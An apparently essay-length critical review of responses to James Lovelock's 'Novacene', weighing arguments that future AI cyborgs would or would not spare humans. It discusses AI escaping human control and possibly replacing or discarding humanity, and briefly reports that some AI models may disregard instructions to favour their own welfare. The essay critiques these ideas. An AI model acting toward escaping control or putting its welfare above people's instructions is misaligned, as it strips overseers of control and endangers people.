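Lovelock calls the bit, a choice between two values such as 0 and 1, "the fundamental particle from which the universe is formed". Crist thinks this claim is a lot to accept without a reference, and quotes Bruce Clarke, who has compared Lovelock's version of Gaia with Lynn Margulis's. Clarke objects to "reading information as substance rather than pattern", because it puts information on the same footing as matter and energy. The same message can exist as ink on paper or as charges in a memory chip, but something has to carry it.

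Dorobantu objects on the basis of physics that Einstein's equation E = mc² lets us treat matter and energy as equivalent, but no such equation connects matter with information, which belongs to a different level of description. The idea of converting one into the other is therefore dubious and may be a category error. He adds that if information is conserved, as some physicists hold, nobody can create more of it. This second point is weaker, because Lovelock presumably means a more useful kind of information than the physicists do. In their sense, the information in a burnt book survives in the smoke and heat, where no one can read it.

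Lovelock's two claims also contradict each other. If the universe already consists of bits, the cyborgs have nothing to convert. He might mean only that they will rearrange matter into something that computes, which is how the futurist Ray Kurzweil describes a similar future. That makes sense, but it would make information a product of what matter does, so the bit would not be a particle.

Krzanowski also questions the supposed step from energy to information. He points out that processing information takes a great deal of energy, so cyborgs would probably need more than we do. He asks why the cosmos would try to understand itself, since it would need some understanding, or at least an urge to understand, before it could begin. He calls the idea of a planet steering its own evolution towards self-awareness a myth, "albeit a nice one".

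Krzanowski recommends the book anyway. He calls it a "treasure trove of intriguing concepts", and several of the ideas he lists have nothing to do with cyborgs. One is Lovelock's remark that finding a new source of cheap fossil fuel would be no better than finding a mine full of heroin.

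## Objections to the claim that AI would spare humans, and to accepting replacement

Lovelock's promise that humans and machines will not go to war reassured some readers. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, a favourable commentary, calls it a core message of the book and contrasts it with the warnings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the businessman Elon Musk. Lovelock bases the promise on his cooling argument, and critics attacked all three of its claims: that cyborgs need a cool Earth, that cooling it requires organic life, and that the life required includes humans.

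### Whether machines need a cool Earth

Tom Chivers, in UnHerd, thought Lovelock had made the cyborgs too powerful for the argument to work. Machines that capable could remove the atmosphere that traps the heat, or turn the whole planet into memory banks and processors.

Lovelock's 47°C limit doesn't rule this out. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock sets it for life on "an ocean planet like the Earth", because water vapour from the sea drives the runaway warming. Without a sea or an atmosphere, that warming can't happen. The Moon gets as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth does, but has no runaway warming. Its surface gets hotter than boiling water around midday, but machines could stay in the shade. Lovelock's cyborgs would also need neither oxygen nor water (Powell, 2019, *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*). Still, getting rid of an ocean is a huge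 job, and the earliest cyborgs would have to live on the Earth as they found it, so Chivers's objection applies mainly to their descendants.

Dorobantu asks why the Sun's heat would be urgent when the overheating is a few hundred million years away. Other writers put it at a billion years or more. Lovelock strengthened this objection in his Discover interview with Powell, where he said that time would seem stretched to beings who think 10,000 times faster than we do. At that rate, a hundred million years would feel like a trillion, and Lovelock said such beings "may not worry" about something so distant.

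Lovelock has two replies. Fisk, in *James Lovelock at 100*, reproduces a passage in which Lovelock says that the consequences of solar overheating are "already upon us", and that only Gaia stops the Earth from becoming like Venus. On this view, life is already keeping the planet cool, and the distant date is when it will no longer be able to. That would be a reason not to wipe out life, if the strong version of the Gaia hypothesis is true. But the danger would build slowly. If every living thing died tomorrow, the carbon in the chalk cliffs would stay there, and volcanoes would take a very long time to put as much back into the air. Fast-thinking machines could use that time to find another way of cooling the planet.

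Lovelock's better reply, which The Economist also reports, is that an old, warm planet might not recover from an asteroid strike or a super-volcano. This answers Dorobantu's question about urgency, because an eruption could come at any time and a prudent cyborg would want the planet cool beforehand.

Lovelock's evidence for this fragility is poor. He mentions a rock about a kilometre wide that hit the South Pacific 2 million years ago and did almost no lasting damage to life. The Earth was about 4.5 billion years old by then, so the example suggests that an old planet can be quite tough. He also says that we are three times more likely to suffer an impact than the dinosaurs were, because craters on the Moon show a steep rise in strikes over the last 290 million years. But the dinosaurs lived within those 290 million years, so the higher rate applied to them too.

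### Whether cooling needs life

Dorobantu also asks whether a superintelligence could invent something better than plankton. Lovelock partly agrees. He expects cyborgs to use geoengineering, and Powell gives the example of covering large areas of the Earth with mirrors. Lovelock also says that only the cyborgs can guide Gaia through the astronomical crises ahead, which implies that they will eventually be better at cooling the planet than organic life is. If they can cool it under a hotter Sun, they can presumably do so under today's Sun too.

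The reply about asteroids and eruptions doesn't answer this objection, and may even count against Lovelock. He says an impact is so dangerous because it could kill the organisms that cool the Earth, but a cyborg worried about that would want a cooling system that can't die.

A more modest argument still holds, which is that it would be foolish to dismantle the living system before a replacement had run reliably for a long time. The living system already works, runs on sunlight and repairs itself, while someone would have to build and maintain the mirrors. This supports Lovelock's statement that cyborgs will need the organic world "initially at least", but not the claim that they will need it permanently.

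Lovelock doesn't expect the arrangement to be permanent. In the later stage that Powell describes, the cyborgs might replace plants with silicon equivalents that generate electricity. Oxygen levels would plummet and the sky would turn brown. Lovelock imagines the cyborgs would not grieve for us, just as we don't mourn our ancestor species. Bruce Clarke, in Gaian Systems' *Lynn Margulis, Autopoietic Gaia, and the Novacene*, says Lovelock "ultimately abandons the biotic constituents" of Gaia, meaning its living parts.

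Oliveira (2023), in *All watched over by machines of loving grace*, a literary study in Portuguese, observes that nothing in the book guarantees that good relations between humans and cyborgs will last. She thinks Lovelock stops speculating while the machines are still looking after us. Her reading is too generous, because he goes on to say that organic Gaia will probably die. He is much less clear about when that will happen. Powell reports that the Novacene could last about a billion years and would be the final era of life on Earth, while Appleyard says that Lovelock gives it about a century.

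### Whether that life includes us

Even if cyborgs kept organic life, they might not keep humans. Meehan Crist, in the London Review of Books, says it is "not at all clear" that Gaia needs humans to control the climate, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep us out of nostalgia or because they have a sense of humour. Dorobantu asks why they wouldn't keep every form of life except us, since no other species has worked so hard against a stable temperature. When Powell made a similar point in the Discover interview, Lovelock agreed that people were making "pretty prideful mistakes" and added that there were too many of us, both of which could give cyborgs reasons to get rid of humans.

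None of Lovelock's replies about heat explains why cyborgs would spare humans. The threat of an eruption gives cyborgs a reason to protect the sea creatures that lock carbon away in chalk, but not to protect humans. His comparison with plants doesn't support the claim either, because people depend on plants as a group but still clear forests and have driven many plant species to extinction.

Lovelock told Powell that cyborgs would find working with us much better than having a war. But avoiding a war is only a reason to cooperate if the other side can fight back, and Lovelock expects us to seem as slow as plants to them. He also told Appleyard that the Novacene would be "an evolution" and not a takeover, because older forms of life survived after mammals appeared. Many did, but our ancestor species died out, and Lovelock compares us to them when he imagines the cyborgs not grieving for us.

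Chivers thinks Lovelock's fundamental mistake is to imagine AIs as human in mind, if not in form. Lovelock's AIs think faster than we do, but they still care about the same things and get bored and impatient. One example is his idea that cyborgs would visit humans as Londoners visit Kew Gardens. Lovelock loved gardens, and he assumed that cyborgs would enjoy looking at slow living things as much as he did.

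Mind Matters' *Pioneer Environmentalist* (2022) objects that Gaia can keep the peace only if she literally exists and has power of her own. This is slightly unfair, because Lovelock's argument relies on the machines' self-interest. But he sometimes writes as if Gaia would step in. At the end of the text in Nautilus, he says the cyborgs would soon be our masters without her "dominating and overwhelming presence". Earlier in the text, he says we will have no more control over them than a pet has over its owner.

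A simpler reason to expect peace at first is that early machines would need people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. Dorobantu says that machines depend on us to program them and switch them on, though he expects this may change. This dependence would give machines a reason to keep humans around whatever the climate was doing, but only while it lasted.

### Whether anyone is responsible

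Even if Lovelock is right about what will happen, whether people should accept it is a separate question. Chivers objected most strongly to Lovelock's belief that the Novacene is inevitable. AI might end poverty and disease or it might kill everyone, and Chivers thinks it is vital to work on making the good outcome more likely. Anyone who treats the future as settled, whether good or bad, abdicates responsibility for it.

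Chivers based this partly on the claim that AIs will be "computers that do what we tell them to do". That now looks too simple, because Nautilus reported in September 2026 that some AI models may disregard instructions and favour their own welfare over people's when faced with simulated pain. His larger point, that the outcome depends on how people build these systems, is if anything stronger if the systems may not obey.

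Lovelock expects his cyborgs to escape human control altogether because, as Oliveira explains, they will have evolved from code they wrote themselves. If so, people would have the most influence before that happens, while they are still deciding what to build, which would make Lovelock's advice not to be afraid rather badly timed.

He does allow for human choice in places. He opposed autonomous weapons and asks how people should plan their "diplomacy" with the cyborgs so that humans can have a peaceful retirement. He calls this a huge problem that technical expertise can't solve, and finds negotiations between the two species almost impossible to imagine. But he doesn't consider whether people should wait to create the cyborgs until someone has solved the problem.

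The reviewer at Bio Based Press questioned whether AI would spare humans, in a piece "drenched in respect and horror". The horror was at where Lovelock's logic led. The reviewer doesn't mind machines that beat world champions at Go or diagnose illness better than doctors. But the book's forecast requires machines that decide for themselves to build new machines, and the reviewer thinks we come closest to this in warfare. Such machines might look peacefully on humanity, "or they might not", so the reviewer argues that people should prevent weapons from developing an independent intelligence.

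Lovelock would have agreed about the weapons. But the worry also weakens his forecast, because he pictures the cyborgs descending from something like the game-playing AlphaZero. If they descended from weapons instead, they might inherit goals unrelated to the climate. The reviewer's solution is also incomplete, because a self-designing machine could be dangerous even if it didn't start out as a weapon.

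### Fatalism and justice

Crist objects to Lovelock's fatalism about the past and present as well as the future. She argues that treating the Anthropocene as a product of evolution makes events seem inevitable and removes the need to consider the suffering that a fairly small part of humanity has inflicted on everyone else. In her view, this "leaves no room for justice", because if everything is nature then politics and power don't matter.

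This is a good objection to the way Lovelock argues. Newcomen's engine and the coal industry may well be products of evolution, in the sense that evolved creatures made them, but so are laws against pollution. If being natural excused the coal industry, it would also justify the laws, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other. People can also be responsible for things that have a natural explanation.

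Crist goes too far, however, when she says that Lovelock nowhere considers that people might cut emissions fast enough for civilisation to continue. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock writes that we have time and should spend it cooling the planet. He recommends that people stop burning any carbon fuel, preferably by switching to nuclear power, and calls present efforts against global warming "vital". Crist herself notes that he calls the reluctance to use nuclear power "auto-genocide", which suggests he thinks human choices matter.

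Lovelock is fatalistic mostly about cyborgs succeeding humans. He wants people to work hard to keep the planet cool and then hand it over. That leaves Crist's question about justice unanswered, because the people who decide to build the cyborgs would be choosing for everyone else, and Lovelock doesn't discuss whether the others should have a say.

### Successors who may feel nothing

Lovelock's main consolation is that the cosmos will go on understanding itself after we are gone. Chivers points out that this may not be true, because a machine could be extremely good at completing tasks without being conscious. If such machines replaced us, they might colonise the galaxy and solve every scientific problem, but nobody would be there to experience any of it. Chivers borrows Bostrom's phrase for such a future, "a Disneyland with no children", and thinks none of those achievements would matter.

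Dorobantu makes the same objection using the philosopher John Searle's distinction between strong AI, which really thinks and is conscious, and weak AI, which only simulates thought. The two would be equally dangerous, because a machine can outsmart people whether or not it feels anything. But only strong AI would give the cosmos the awakening that Lovelock wants, so his forecast depends on the unstated assumption that AI will be conscious.

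Dorobantu is a theologian, but his objection doesn't depend on belief in God, and he notes that it also works for a utilitarian who judges actions by the wellbeing of conscious beings. He overstates it a little when he says that mindless cyborgs are at least as likely as conscious ones, because he also says that we are completely in the dark about whether machines could be conscious. The objection holds without that estimate, because handing the planet to successors that may feel nothing risks everything Lovelock hopes to preserve. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon made a related point when he told Powell that specific predictions about AI depend on untested answers to questions about how brains work and what consciousness is.

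Even if the cyborgs were conscious, it would not follow that humans should make way for them. People welcome the birth of a child without believing that the parents must disappear.

### The midwife proposal

The midwife proposal nonetheless implies that humans should make way. Dorobantu applies the name to both Lovelock and Kurzweil. Kurzweil thinks humans will merge with machines, while Lovelock thinks humans will gradually fade away. Both believe the universe's purpose is to become filled with intelligence.

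Dorobantu's most important moral objection is that if filling the universe with intelligence is the ultimate goal, people might come to judge everything, including each other, by how much it contributes to that goal. A person who did nothing to advance the Novacene would have no obvious value. "Good" would mean whatever speeds it up, and resistance could become a form of evil. His example of such resistance is refusing to augment oneself, though this fits Kurzweil better than Lovelock, who doesn't expect people to merge with machines.

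This objection doesn't require theology, and it is a familiar one to any view that makes one distant goal more important than everything else. Dorobantu accepts that neither man intended such a morality, and Lovelock's life supports him. Lovelock was a conscientious objector in the Second World War and told Appleyard that he had never stopped being a pacifist. But his kindness did not come from his theory of the cosmos, and nothing in the theory requires it.

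Dorobantu also disputes the purpose, pointing out that under the second law of thermodynamics the universe moves from order towards disorder, the opposite of what the midwife proposal predicts. A defender could reply that intelligence can grow in one place while disorder increases overall, as life has done on Earth. The example is more useful against the moral conclusion, because nobody thinks we have a duty to increase disorder just because the universe tends towards it, and a tendency towards intelligence wouldn't create a duty either.

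He then asks what the intelligence would be for once it had filled the universe. Anyone could fairly ask this, but his answer is theological. In the Christian accounts he prefers, the world exists so that humans and God can meet in a free relationship of love. He finds it hard to see what could give such beings a purpose without an eternal God. He also argues that because humans bear the image of God, and because God became human in Jesus Christ, we are "in a way enough", and evolution doesn't need to produce anything better. Readers who don't share his faith have no reason to accept this part of the argument, but they could reach a similar conclusion if they think people matter for their own sake.

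Not every religious reader objected. In *Book Review*, written for a Methodist publication, Skelton notes that the book raises the theological question of whether human life is the pinnacle of creation. He doesn't try to answer it, and he recommends the book as "an important read".

### Comfort in being a link

Russell Warfield, in Resurgence, was the reviewer most willing to give up the idea that humans are the pinnacle of life. He calls the book "unapologetically loopy" and says some of its passages on overheating are among the most frightening he has ever read. Even so, he finds something "strangely comforting" in Lovelock's attack on the assumption that humans are central to the cosmos. He asks whether it would be so bad to see ourselves as a link in the chain of life and not its endpoint, and says this is surely better than outright extinction.

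The first half of this is attractive. It can be a relief not to be the point of the universe, and many environmentalists already think of humanity as one species among many. But the comparison with extinction works only for the early Novacene, when humans and cyborgs live "more or less in harmony". Lovelock expects organic life to die out later, so in the long run humans would still go extinct, though they would leave successors.

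It is also odd to find humility in the book, because it gives humans a flattering role. Dorobantu points out that the midwife proposal has its own version of human exceptionalism, since only humans can bring about the change from biological to electronic life. Lovelock presents humans as the only beings that understand the universe, and as the origin of all others that ever will.

Despite her objections, Crist also reads the book sympathetically. She suggests that it is one man's attempt to make meaning out of his life while believing that humanity is doomed, and calls it "a rejection of nihilism". Lovelock repeatedly reminds readers that the Sun will eventually destroy life on Earth whatever we do about the climate. He responds with a "shout of joy" at how much people have learned, and hopes that our contribution will not be entirely forgotten.

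This reading explains why the book can move even readers who reject its argument. If nothing on Earth can last, it makes sense to care about what we pass on. But the Sun won't make Earth uninhabitable for something like a billion years, and the end Lovelock asks readers to accept could come within a century or two.
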